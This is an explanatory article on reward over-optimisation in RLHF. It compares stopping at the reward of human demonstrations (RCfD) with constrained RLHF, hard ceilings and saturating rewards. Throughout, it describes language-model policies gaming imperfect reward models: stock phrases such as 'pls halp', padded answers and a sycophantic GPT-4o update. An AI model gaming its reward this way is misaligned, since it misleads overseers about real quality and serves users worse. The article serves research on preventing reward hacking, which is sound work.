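# Reward targets in RLHF: stopping at the reward of human demonstrations or maximising reward

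## How a reward model trains a language model, and how it gets exploited

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write text that people prefer. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any answer a score. Further training then changes the language model so that its answers score higher. The score stands in for quality because people cannot judge every answer that training produces. Training usually maximises the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from. The alternative is to choose a target score in advance and stop there.

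Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. Their example summaries, each the one annotators had picked from a pair, scored 4.14 on average, and the model reached 5.64 when trained without a penalty. The researchers propose Reward Calibration from Demonstration (RCfD), which trains the model to match the example's score on the same post. Others would put the limit elsewhere, or set no limit and rely on the penalty. Stopping early makes most sense if some of the rise from 4.14 to 5.64 is not real improvement, and whether that can happen depends on where the scores come from.

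### From demonstrations to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard three-step recipe for RLHF. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text from the internet, into InstructGPT, a family of models that follow written instructions.

In the first step, contractors wrote answers, called demonstrations, that showed the behaviour OpenAI wanted. The demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trained GPT-3 to reproduce them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. SFT gets the model to answer in roughly the right manner, but it only measures how well the model predicts each next token, not how good the whole answer is.

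The second step supplies that missing judgment. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and the dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so this is a cheap way to collect comparisons. The reward model is a copy of an SFT model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt x and an answer y and puts out a single number, r(x, y). To connect that number to the rankings, the recipe uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

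P(A preferred to B, given x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives the recorded choice. Equal scores mean even odds, a one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead, as with the summaries, means 88%. The labels are noisy, since the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

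The third step is the reinforcement learning. The language model in training is now the policy, meaning a probability distribution π over answers to each prompt. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the probabilities a little towards answers that scored well. A frozen copy of the SFT model serves as the reference model, π_ref. The objective is to maximise the average of

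r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

over prompts x and the policy's own answers y. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient β sets the price: at β = 0.1, a policy that has moved ten nats pays one point of reward. (InstructGPT's final version added a term for ordinary internet text, because PPO alone had made the model worse at some standard language tasks.)

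*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model saw in training. The second reason matters more here because no person reads the answers during PPO, so if the reward model is wrong about some unusual kind of text, nothing in the reward corrects it.

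### What a score of 4 means

The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Add any number c(x) to every score for prompt x, and the difference stays as it was:

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. A reward model that gives two summaries of a post 4 and 6 therefore fits the comparisons exactly as well as one that gives them 104 and 106, and the constant can differ from one prompt to the next. A trained network does settle on particular values, but people's choices do not determine those values because people never compared answers across prompts. Scores are meaningful only relative to those of other answers to the same prompt, so a summary that scores 6 on one post is not necessarily better than a summary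 that scores 4 on another.

The constant c(x) does not affect maximisation, because it adds the same amount to the reward whatever the policy writes. Nor does it affect a target taken from the reward of another answer to the same prompt, since that target shifts by the same amount. But a fixed target, such as a reward of 4 on every prompt, could be trivially easy to reach on one post and out of reach on the next, for reasons unrelated to the summaries.

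Before PPO, InstructGPT's developers added a bias to the reward model so that the demonstrations scored zero on average, as Stiennon and colleagues had done two years earlier with human-written reference summaries. This shift doesn't give PPO a target, because it leaves the differences between scores unchanged. If the demonstrations averaged 4, a score of 4 becomes 0 and a score of 6 becomes 2, so PPO still gains 2 by moving from the lower score to the higher one. The only effect is that zero now means "level with the average demonstration", and even that holds only across the whole dataset, because a single bias cannot cancel a constant that varies by prompt.

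### When the score rises and quality falls

To test how far they could optimise against a reward model before it stopped being useful, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies against an early version of theirs, using KL penalties of different strengths. They then asked labelers to compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but as optimisation increased, the labelers' ratings fell behind the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions.

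The policy trained furthest from the starting model, about 250 nats away, wrote bizarre summaries. One post was by a 28-year-old in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Of the eight samples in the paper, four contain the words "stubbornly postponees" and five end in "pls halp", whatever the post was about. The samples still convey the rough gist of each post, but the policy had learned to repeat stock phrases that this reward model overrated.

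This is called over-optimisation, where the proxy reward (the reward model's score) keeps rising while real quality falls. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly, by the same measure, on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy does improve at what the reward model measures, even on new prompts, but the reward model measures quality imperfectly. His examples, such as long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, are milder than the gymnastics summary and probably more typical. He also describes the GPT-4o update of April 2025, after which the model flattered users to an extreme degree, and notes that comparison data that gives too much weight to sounding supportive can reinforce such behaviour.

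### Measuring the turning point

The labelers' curve showed that a turning point exists. Locating it for many reward models would take too many human labels and be too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labelers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called it the "gold" model and treated its score as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

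They optimised with PPO, mostly without the KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the policy and selects the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

One riddle from the experiment shows how a wider search can find an answer that the proxy overrates. The riddle asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy scored a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris highest, at 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34.

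Single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions followed smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let the gold score start at zero. The fits were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are positive constants that depend on the reward model and on the method. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down. The researchers chose both formulas because they fitted, not because a theory predicted them, and the reinforcement learning curve cannot be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula did pass a proper test, though. They settled on it with data up to n = 1,000 and then ran the experiment out to n = 60,000, where it still held.

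The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). If a = 1 and b = 0.2 (illustrative values, not fitted ones), the peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The gold score there is 1.25. Picking from about forty times as many answers (n = 60,000) lowers the gold score by about 7%, to 1.16, even though the proxy score is higher.

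For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and its height is b times that distance. Because of the exponential, the peak's location is very sensitive to a/b. If a better reward model raises a/b from 3 to 4, d at the peak grows by a factor of 2.7 and the KL divergence by a factor of 7.4. Gao and colleagues found that b shrinks steadily as the proxy reward model grows, while a hardly changes, so larger reward models could take much more optimisation before quality began to fall. Policy size mattered less, as a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

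The score at which quality peaks depends on the reward model and the optimisation method. Neither formula has a term for demonstrations, so the peak need not fall at the score of a human-written answer. In the summary example, quality might start to fall at a score of 3, at 5, or at some point above 6 that the run never reaches.

### Why quality turns down at all

True quality can keep rising as a model is optimised against an imperfect measure. Suppose that the proxy score is true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point above average in true quality. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but a higher score still always predicts better quality, so stopping early would only lose improvement. Gao and colleagues proved a version of this result and concluded that simple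 noise could not fully explain their findings, because their gold scores did fall.

They attribute most of the fall to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Suppose longer answers were better in every comparison in that data. The model may then reward length itself, even in answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length makes them worse. Optimisation moves the policy towards such text. The safety argument for stopping early depends on such errors becoming serious within the range of scores that training reaches.

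In the same experiment, PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a KL limit that suits one method is wrong for the other. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO started with a wider gap between the scores and peaked at a higher gold score. This mildly supports setting the limit on the reward itself.

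Runs with different KL penalty strengths β all followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence. A stronger penalty made a run settle earlier along that curve, so it worked like stopping the run early. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings, so it is weak evidence against penalties in general.

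### How well the curves have held up

The experiment's main weakness is that it replaces human judges with a gold model, which makes its own mistakes. In the riddle, the best of 30,000 answers was a sentence calling a pothole "a structural vulnerability", and the gold model scored it above the sponge. The proxies also shared the gold model's architecture and learned from its labels without any human noise. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their set-up did not cover the gap between what labelers choose and what people really want. Stiennon and colleagues used human judges and found the same rise and fall, which supports the general shape but not the particular formulas.

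Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later tested the formulas on methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model, and found that overoptimisation still occurs. They replaced the gold score with the share of comparisons the policy won when GPT-4 was the judge. To their surprise, the reinforcement learning formula fitted this too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

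Gao and colleagues had found that more comparison data raised the gold score, but could not describe the relationship cleanly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a formula. In a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, they prove that the gain in true quality is at most

s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

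K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, the ceiling rises with the square root of K, much like the early part of the older curves. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the reference model cannot raise the ceiling, because the comparisons do not contain enough information to find anything better. The bound does not determine how fast quality falls after that.

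Because of the logarithm, the maximum gain rises slowly as data is added. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the useful KL budget from about 7 nats to about 13, and the maximum gain by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues checked the dependence on data over the same range, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold score rose with the square root of log M, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, the square root fit barely better than a plain logarithm (it explained 99.2% of the variation against 99.0%), but its advantage was clearer for the larger proxies.

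This experiment also used a model in place of people. It selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, whereas Gao and colleagues also trained a policy with PPO. The experiment provides good evidence for the early rise but little about the collapse under heavy training. If the result carries over to real RLHF, the right KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and developers would have to choose a new budget whenever they retrain the reward model on more data.

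## The case for stopping at the demonstration's reward

A KL budget limits how far the policy can move from the reference model but doesn't change the reward, so training still favours higher scores at any distance. Rita and colleagues argue that developers have neglected the option of limiting the reward itself. Under RCfD, an answer's reward is highest when its score matches that of the demonstration for the same prompt. Scoring higher brings no further gain, which removes the incentive to find text that the reward model overrates.

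The demonstration's reward is a natural place to stop because the demonstration's writer wasn't trying to score well on a reward model. Ordinary good writing earned that score, so a policy should be able to reach it without exploiting the reward model's errors. A policy that scores higher may have found a better way to answer or an error in the reward model, and the score alone doesn't show which. Demonstrations also tend to resemble the text that reward models learn from, which matters because Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in quality to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

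Stopping at the demonstrations' reward is also practical, because a developer can score the demonstrations before training and know roughly what reward the policy should reach. With a KL penalty, the developer has to train the policy to see the effect of a given β, so finding a good value takes several expensive runs.

A developer with demonstrations could use SFT to train the policy to copy them. During SFT, the model predicts each token after text that a person wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. This mismatch, called exposure bias, means that an early mistake leaves the model continuing unfamiliar text, where it makes more mistakes. RCfD avoids it by scoring complete answers that the policy wrote itself. RCfD also gives the policy more freedom. Many different summaries of a post might score 4, and RCfD accepts any of them, while SFT favours one particular wording. Rita and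 colleagues even suggest that human scores could be a good enough target for imitating people without seeing the text they wrote.

### Origins in robotics

RCfD adapts demonstration-guided reinforcement learning, an approach to robotics for which Rita and colleagues cite Stefan Schaal's *Learning from Demonstration* (1996). A robot learns by trial and error, guided by recordings of an expert doing the same task. The recordings can show the robot what to try, reduce the number of attempts it needs, or keep its movements realistic. Robots often train in a simulator whose physics is only approximately right, and they can learn movements that work only there. Similarly, a policy trained against a reward model, which only approximates human preferences, can learn to produce text that scores well on that model but that people don't prefer.

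Rita and colleagues point to two remedies from 2018. DeepMimic, a method for teaching physical skills to simulated characters, added a reward term that kept each motion close to a recorded one. Yuke Zhu and colleagues used a discriminator, a network that detects when a movement doesn't match the demonstrations, and added its output to the reward.

*Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023), a survey, covers methods that reward closeness to a particular demonstration and methods that match the overall distribution of the expert's behaviour. RCfD takes the first approach. The most similar methods in the survey are probably those that reward a robot for approaching the demonstration's final state, with the distance measured inside a learned network. Like RCfD, these methods specify the end point but not how to reach it. However, RCfD's end point is a single number,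 the demonstration's reward, which carries much less information about an answer than a final state does about a robot's task.

Demonstrations can also limit the policy instead of the reward. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2024) analyses a method that first trains a policy to copy the expert, then uses a KL penalty to keep it close to that copy during later training. The researchers prove that the amount of trial and error needed to find a good policy falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The method is close to ordinary RLHF, where training starts from the SFT model and a KL penalty keeps the policy near it. Rita and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in their RCfD runs, so the reward target was the only constraint.

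### One step of training

If y_d is the demonstration for prompt x, the RCfD reward for an answer y is

R_CfD(x, y) = −[ r(x, y) − r(x, y_d) ]²

The highest possible value is zero, which the policy earns when the two scores are equal.

A training step runs as in ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model scores the demonstration as well as the policy's answer, and the formula turns the two scores into a reward. The demonstration is not part of the policy's input. The training code then standardises the rewards by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. PPO makes answers with a positive standardised reward more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Because the reward model and the demonstrations don't change during training, a developer can score all the demonstrations once beforehand.

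Suppose a batch contains three answers that score 1, 4 and 6, and each demonstration scores 4. The table shows the answers' rewards under ordinary maximisation, RCfD and a one-sided variant discussed below, with standardised values in brackets.

| Reward model's score | Maximisation | RCfD | One-sided variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (−1.30) | −9 (−1.27) | 1 (−1.41) |
| 4 | 4 (+0.16) | 0 (+1.18) | 4 (+0.71) |
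| 6 | 6 (+1.14) | −4 (+0.09) | 4 (+0.71) |

Maximisation pushes the policy mainly towards the answer that scored 6, while RCfD pushes it towards the one that scored 4. RCfD barely pushes the policy away from the answer that scored 6, because the very poor answer drags down the batch's average RCfD reward. In a batch scoring 4, 4 and 6, the standardised reward of the answer that scored 6 would be −1.41. So RCfD mostly improves weak answers at first, and strongly discourages high scores only once most of the batch is near the target.

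### A limit that does not penalise better answers

An answer that scores 6 might simply be better than the demonstration. RCfD still gives it −4, the same as an answer that scores 2. A gentler rule would use the smaller of the two scores as the reward:

min{ r(x, y), r(x, y_d) }

A one-sided version rewards every improvement up to the demonstration's score and gives the same reward for any score above it. Rita and colleagues tested only the two-sided version, which penalises scores above the demonstration's as well as scores below it.

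*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes a similar rule with a fixed threshold. The researchers used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and found that language models learned to increase their reward by repeating themselves. Their "Clip" mechanism subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero (min(r − η, 0)). No step can then earn more than zero, so adding steps can't raise the total. The researchers report that this alleviated the problem. Replacing η with the demonstration's score gives the one-sided rule above, apart from a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect which answer is best.

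RCfD is the better version if answers that score above the demonstration usually do so by exploiting the reward model, which the one-sided rule does not correct. The one-sided rule is better if those answers usually score higher because they are better, since RCfD would discourage real improvement.

Another weakness of the one-sided rule is that it favours policies that average above the demonstration's score. A policy's scores vary from one sample to the next, and the rule lowers the reward for falling short but not for overshooting. Suppose the demonstration scores 4 and a policy's answers land two points above or below its average, equally often. If the policy averages 4, its answers score 2 and 6, which earn 2 and 4, or 3 on average. If it averages 6, its answers score 4 and 8, and both earn the full 4. The more the scores vary, the further above the demonstration the policy has to aim.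 If summaries varied this much, the limit would hardly matter, since even the run with no limit averaged only 5.64. Under RCfD, the best average is exactly 4, however much the scores vary.

On the other hand, RCfD does more harm than the one-sided rule when the demonstration is poor. If a hurried annotator's summary scores 1, RCfD trains the policy to lower its own summaries to that score, whereas under the one-sided rule the policy learns little from that prompt.

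### What follows from the formula

Rita and colleagues don't derive the properties below. They are analysis, and they follow from the formula alone.

Each prompt's scores include an arbitrary constant c(x), which cancels when RCfD takes the difference between the response's score and the demonstration's. The target therefore has the same meaning on every prompt, which is that the response is predicted to tie with the demonstration in a comparison. Maximisation trains the policy to win that comparison by as much as possible.

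The squared difference also makes consistency matter. If the policy's scores on a prompt have mean μ and variance σ², the average loss (the RCfD reward without its minus sign) is

(μ − r(x, y_d))² + σ²

If the demonstration scores 4, a policy that scores 2 and 6 equally often matches it on average, but its variance of 4 gives it a loss of 4. A policy that always scores 4 has a loss of zero, and one that always scores 3 has a loss of 1. RCfD therefore ranks a policy that is reliably a little worse than the demonstration above one that matches it only on average. Maximising reward would reverse that ranking. Only the scores have to be consistent, so the wording can still vary from sample to sample.

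This complicates the claim that RCfD aligns the policy's distribution of scores with that of the demonstrations. Suppose either of two people might have written the demonstration for a post, and one's summary would score 3 and the other's 5. The policy has no information about which summary it will be compared with. If it always scores 4, its loss is 1. If it scores 3 and 5 equally often, as people would, its average loss is 2. So RCfD favours scores that vary less on a single prompt than people's would. Across many prompts the distributions can still match if most of the variation is between prompts, and they were close in Rita and colleagues' runs.

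Reproducing the spread on a single prompt would take a reward that depends on several answers together. *MaD-RL* (2026) does this for categories of output. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, sorts them into categories, and compares the category frequencies with a target distribution. It then turns the mismatch into a reward for the individual answers and combines this with a reward for correctness.

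The most serious weakness of RCfD's formula is that every text with the target score earns the same reward, including bad ones. Suppose the demonstration scores 4, a weak summary scores 2, and a stock phrase that the reward model overrates adds another 2. With the phrase added, the weak summary earns the maximum reward, just as the demonstration would. RCfD limits how much a policy can gain from exploiting the reward model, but it does nothing to discourage exploitation that raises a score up to the target.

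This leaves a gap in the argument that a human score is reachable without tricks. The person who wrote the demonstration could reach its score without them, but a 7-billion-parameter model that writes less well may reach it more easily by padding. In a mild case from Rita and colleagues, RCfD's summaries matched the examples' average score but were more than three times as long. Without a KL penalty, the objective also doesn't favour the texts closest to the reference model among those that hit the target.

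### What the method needs from its demonstrations

Rita and colleagues acknowledge that RCfD can only train on prompts that come with a demonstration. Ordinary RLHF needs only the prompts at this stage, and those are much cheaper to collect. The researchers suggest getting demonstrations by filtering existing datasets for good examples, asking annotators to mark high-quality answers, or sampling answers from a stronger model.

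These shortcuts can weaken the case for the method. The 22,000 demonstrations in the summary experiment were the winners from pairs of generated summaries, so someone had judged them to be good but no person had written them. If they came from a model that had itself been trained against a reward model, they could contain the tricks that the target is supposed to exclude. The reward model was also trained on preference data from the same Reddit collection, and may have learned to give these winners high scores. If so, their average of 4.14 overstates what new writing of the same quality would score.

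Rita and colleagues also propose, as future work, training a second model to predict the demonstration's score from the prompt alone, which would remove the need for a demonstration on every prompt. In principle little would be lost, because the best a policy can do under RCfD is to match the average score of the demonstrations it might be compared with, which such a model would estimate. However, the predictor would also have to estimate the arbitrary constant c(x) for prompts outside its training data, and any error would shift the target directly.

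Rita and colleagues also concede that RCfD inherits biases from the demonstrations. It may avoid copying the demonstrators' style, since the policy never sees their words, but it copies differences in the demonstrations' rewards. If annotators took less care over posts about some topic, the reward targets for those posts would be lower and the policy would learn to write worse summaries of them. They add that the method relies heavily on the quality of the starting model and the fairness of the reward model.

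### Related work since 2024

Rita and colleagues published RCfD in the Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in August 2024. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested RCfD independently or extended it, so support for the exact method comes from one team's experiments with 7-billion-parameter models.

Researchers have worked more on related ideas. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes "alignment from demonstration", in which developers learn the reward model from expert answers instead of comparisons. RCfD keeps an existing reward model and uses demonstrations only to decide where to stop.

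Matching more than one number would make bad texts less likely to hit the target by chance. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) takes this much further than RCfD. The method runs the policy's outputs and the reference completions through a frozen network, and trains the policy until their average features agree. On coding and translation tasks, it consistently beat SFT and equalled the accuracy of reinforcement learning with a reward for verified answers. The researchers have tried it only on models of up to 7 billion parameters and on short outputs. These results suggest that a model can learn from demonstrations without copying them word for word, but they don't show that matching a single score is enough.

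Another option is to use demonstrations only for what a test can't check. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) rewards a correct answer with a discriminator's score for how much it resembles human work, and gives an incorrect answer zero. In a bug-fixing task, training on correctness alone gave the highest accuracy but led the model to rewrite far more code than people do. SFT kept the edits small but fixed fewer bugs. The combined reward kept accuracy high and came close to human editing habits. Demonstrations don't limit correctness under this method, which is an advantage over RCfD wherever a reliable test exists.

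*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) is the closest recent comparison between imitating demonstrations and maximising a score. Its method, PARED, describes each answer by eight features, including its length and a language model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple discriminator uses these features to learn to tell demonstrations from the policy's answers, and the policy receives more reward for answers that look like demonstrations. The researchers compared this with directly maximising the average of the two ratings. The demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, not from humans as the title suggests, and a single judge model decided which answers were better.

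The results were mixed. After SFT, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with PARED beat the original model in 85.8% of decided comparisons, compared with 73.8% for maximising the ratings and 79.0% for SFT alone. Without SFT first, PARED and maximisation each won about 72%. With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model after SFT, maximisation did better, with a win rate of 75.9% compared with 61.8% for PARED.

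Wiliński and colleagues also found that a reward learned from demonstrations can still be exploited. When they froze the discriminator after its first fit, the Qwen policy's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By then the discriminator rated a demonstration above a policy answer in only about 8% of random pairs. Refitting the discriminator during training kept answers near 648 tokens and raised the win rate from 58.1% to 85.8%. The frozen version failed because the policy could keep increasing its reward after its answers outscored the demonstrations. RCfD's squared penalty would have discouraged that overshoot, but a long answer that matched a demonstration's score would still have earned full reward.

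## The case for a limit set somewhere else

As reward rises, output quality may peak above or below the demonstration's score. Stopping at that score gives up real improvement if the peak is higher, while a policy that matches it is already over-optimised if the peak is lower. Some researchers who accept that reward needs a limit therefore see no reason to take it from a demonstration.

### Constrained RLHF

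The most direct alternative is to stop where quality peaks. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) calls this the proxy point, the value of a proxy reward beyond which further increases lower measured quality. Finding it requires some way to assess true quality, such as human ratings of the policy at different stages of training.

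Their method trains a model on several rewards at once. In their dialogue experiment, one reward measures how closely a reply's wording matches a reference reply, and another measures whether the two have the same intent, such as informing or asking. Developers usually add such rewards together with fixed weights. But each reward has its own proxy point, so developers must either stop when the first reward reaches its point, before the second has reached its own, or continue and over-optimise the first.

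Constrained RLHF gives each reward its own threshold θ_i, set at its proxy point. Let v_i be the policy's average score on reward i, and v_0 its average on a main objective. Moskovitz and colleagues propose closeness to the reference model (the negative of the KL divergence) as the main objective. Ordinary RLHF maximises reward and charges for KL divergence. Here the policy has to reach certain scores and should move as little as possible to get there. The two goals combine in a Lagrangian, the standard tool for optimising under constraints:

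L(π, μ) = v_0 + Σ μ_i (v_i − θ_i)

Each μ_i is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training adjusts along with the policy, so nobody has to choose it by hand. Policy updates increase L, and multiplier updates decrease it. Suppose a reward's threshold is 4 and the policy averages 3. The bracket is then −1, so L falls as the multiplier grows, and later policy updates give that reward more weight. If the policy averages 5, the bracket is positive, so the multiplier shrinks towards zero and the reward loses its influence on policy updates.

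Raw multipliers made training unstable, so the researchers passed each one through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which keeps the weights between 0 and 1. With N rewards, the main objective, staying close to the reference model, gets a weight of N minus the sum of the reward weights. If one of two rewards is well short of its threshold and has a weight of 0.9, and the other has reached its threshold and has a weight of 0.2, the main objective gets 2 − 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.9. Even in the idealised theory, only the averages of the policies and multipliers over training are guaranteed to settle, so the final policy's scores may still swing above and below their thresholds.

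Moskovitz and colleagues compare four versions, which differ in how they use the threshold.

| Version | Rule for each reward | Main objective | If the score passes the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO | At least θ | Stay close to the reference model | The reward's weight falls towards zero |
| All-PPO | At most θ | Maximise the weighted sum of rewards | A growing counterweight pushes the score down |
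| ξ-PPO | Exactly θ | Stay close to the reference model | The reward's weight can turn negative |
| PPO-SAT | Squared distance to θ | None beyond hitting the thresholds | The reward falls |

A constraint of "at least θ" acts as a limit because, once the policy reaches the threshold, nothing pushes that reward higher except other rewards that happen to rise with it. The main objective also pulls the policy back towards the reference model. ξ-PPO corrects overshooting too, because it replaces the sigmoid with a function that runs from −1 to 1. All-PPO is the most literal way to maximise up to a limit, but its objective and its constraints pull the same scores in opposite directions, which makes oscillation more likely. PPO-SAT has the same squared form as RCfD, but it uses a fixed threshold instead of the demonstration's score and again needs hand-picked weights.

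The constraints in μ-PPO, All-PPO and ξ-PPO apply to the policy's average score, so a policy can exploit the reward model on some prompts if it scores low on others. PPO-SAT, like RCfD, also penalises the spread of scores.

An average has one advantage, though. The arbitrary constant c(x) in a Bradley-Terry reward model changes from prompt to prompt, but over a fixed set of prompts it shifts the policy's average and the measured proxy point by the same amount. A threshold on the average therefore keeps its meaning as long as the mix of prompts stays the same. (Moskovitz and colleagues avoided the problem altogether, because both of their rewards had fixed scales.)

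Many RLHF developers already use a multiplier of this kind, β, for the KL penalty. Moskovitz and colleagues note that PPO implementations commonly raise β when the KL divergence exceeds a chosen level and lower it when the divergence falls below that level. Constrained RLHF applies the same mechanism to the rewards.

### Hard ceilings

A simpler limit is the one-sided variant of RCfD with a constant c in place of the demonstration's score:

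min{ r(x, y), c }

The experiments in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; since revised) include a ceiling of c = 5.

A ceiling works well with a KL penalty. For any reward u(x, y), the policy that maximises the average of u minus β times the KL divergence is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( u(x, y) / β )

Two answers above the ceiling earn the same reward, so the exponential multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and their ratio stays the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model is a thousand times as likely to write a plain summary as one ending in "pls halp". If both score above the ceiling, the ideal trained policy keeps that ratio. Without a ceiling, a higher score for the odd summary could make it the more likely of the two.

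A fixed ceiling is weak because it uses one constant for every prompt. Suppose the ceiling is 5, the starting model's summaries of one post score between 1 and 3, and its summaries of another score between 6 and 9. On the first post, a policy can gain at least two points by adding stock phrases that the reward model overrates before the ceiling has any effect. On the second, every summary gets 5 and the policy learns nothing, although the reward model predicts that people would prefer the best summary to the worst 95% of the time. The gap between the two posts' scores may come entirely from the arbitrary constant c(x). Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, reject a fixed level for this reason, and add that a developer can't tell from the number alone whether it is too high or too low.

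Some clipping rules set no lasting limit on reward. One that Fu and colleagues test clips each score to within one standard deviation of a running mean. If scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, the ceiling is 5. Once the average reaches 5, with the same standard deviation, the ceiling rises to 6. The rule restrains outliers, but the policy can keep raising its reward indefinitely.

### Rewards that level off

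With a hard ceiling, an extra point of reward counts in full just below the limit and not at all just above it. A saturating reward makes this change gradual.

Wang and colleagues derive one from probability theory. Suppose that every answer is either good or not. The ideal policy would write what the reference model writes when its answers are good. By Bayes' rule, this policy is proportional to

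π_ref(y | x) · p(good | x, y)

The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(u(x, y)/β). If the reward u is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good, then at β = 1 this policy is the reference policy π_ref conditioned on the answer being good. A smaller β favours good answers more strongly.

That leaves the meaning of "good". Wang and colleagues count an answer as good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer for the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model supplies this probability, and the reward becomes

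u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) )

where r_ref(x) is the reference answer's score. They call this the log-sigmoid-centered (LSC) transformation. The arbitrary constant cancels, as it does in RCfD.

One example compares two very good answers, the first with a 99% chance of beating the reference and the second with a 99.9% chance. People would barely notice the difference, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably. Yet at β = 1, training on the raw score multiplies the odds of the second answer against the first by 10, compared with 1.01 for training on the log-sigmoid-centered (LSC) reward.

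The reference can be any answer, so the developer chooses where the reward levels off. Wang and colleagues recommend a level that represents a good answer, that the policy can reach, and at which the reward model still makes meaningful predictions. For harmlessness, they use refusals such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they use the 85th percentile of the scores for the SFT model's answers to the prompt, which is about one standard deviation above the mean if the scores follow a normal distribution. To estimate it, they sample and score 64 answers per prompt, then train one model to predict the mean score and another to predict the standard deviation. The helpfulness method needs no demonstrations, so it works on any prompt, but any error in the predictions moves the limit.

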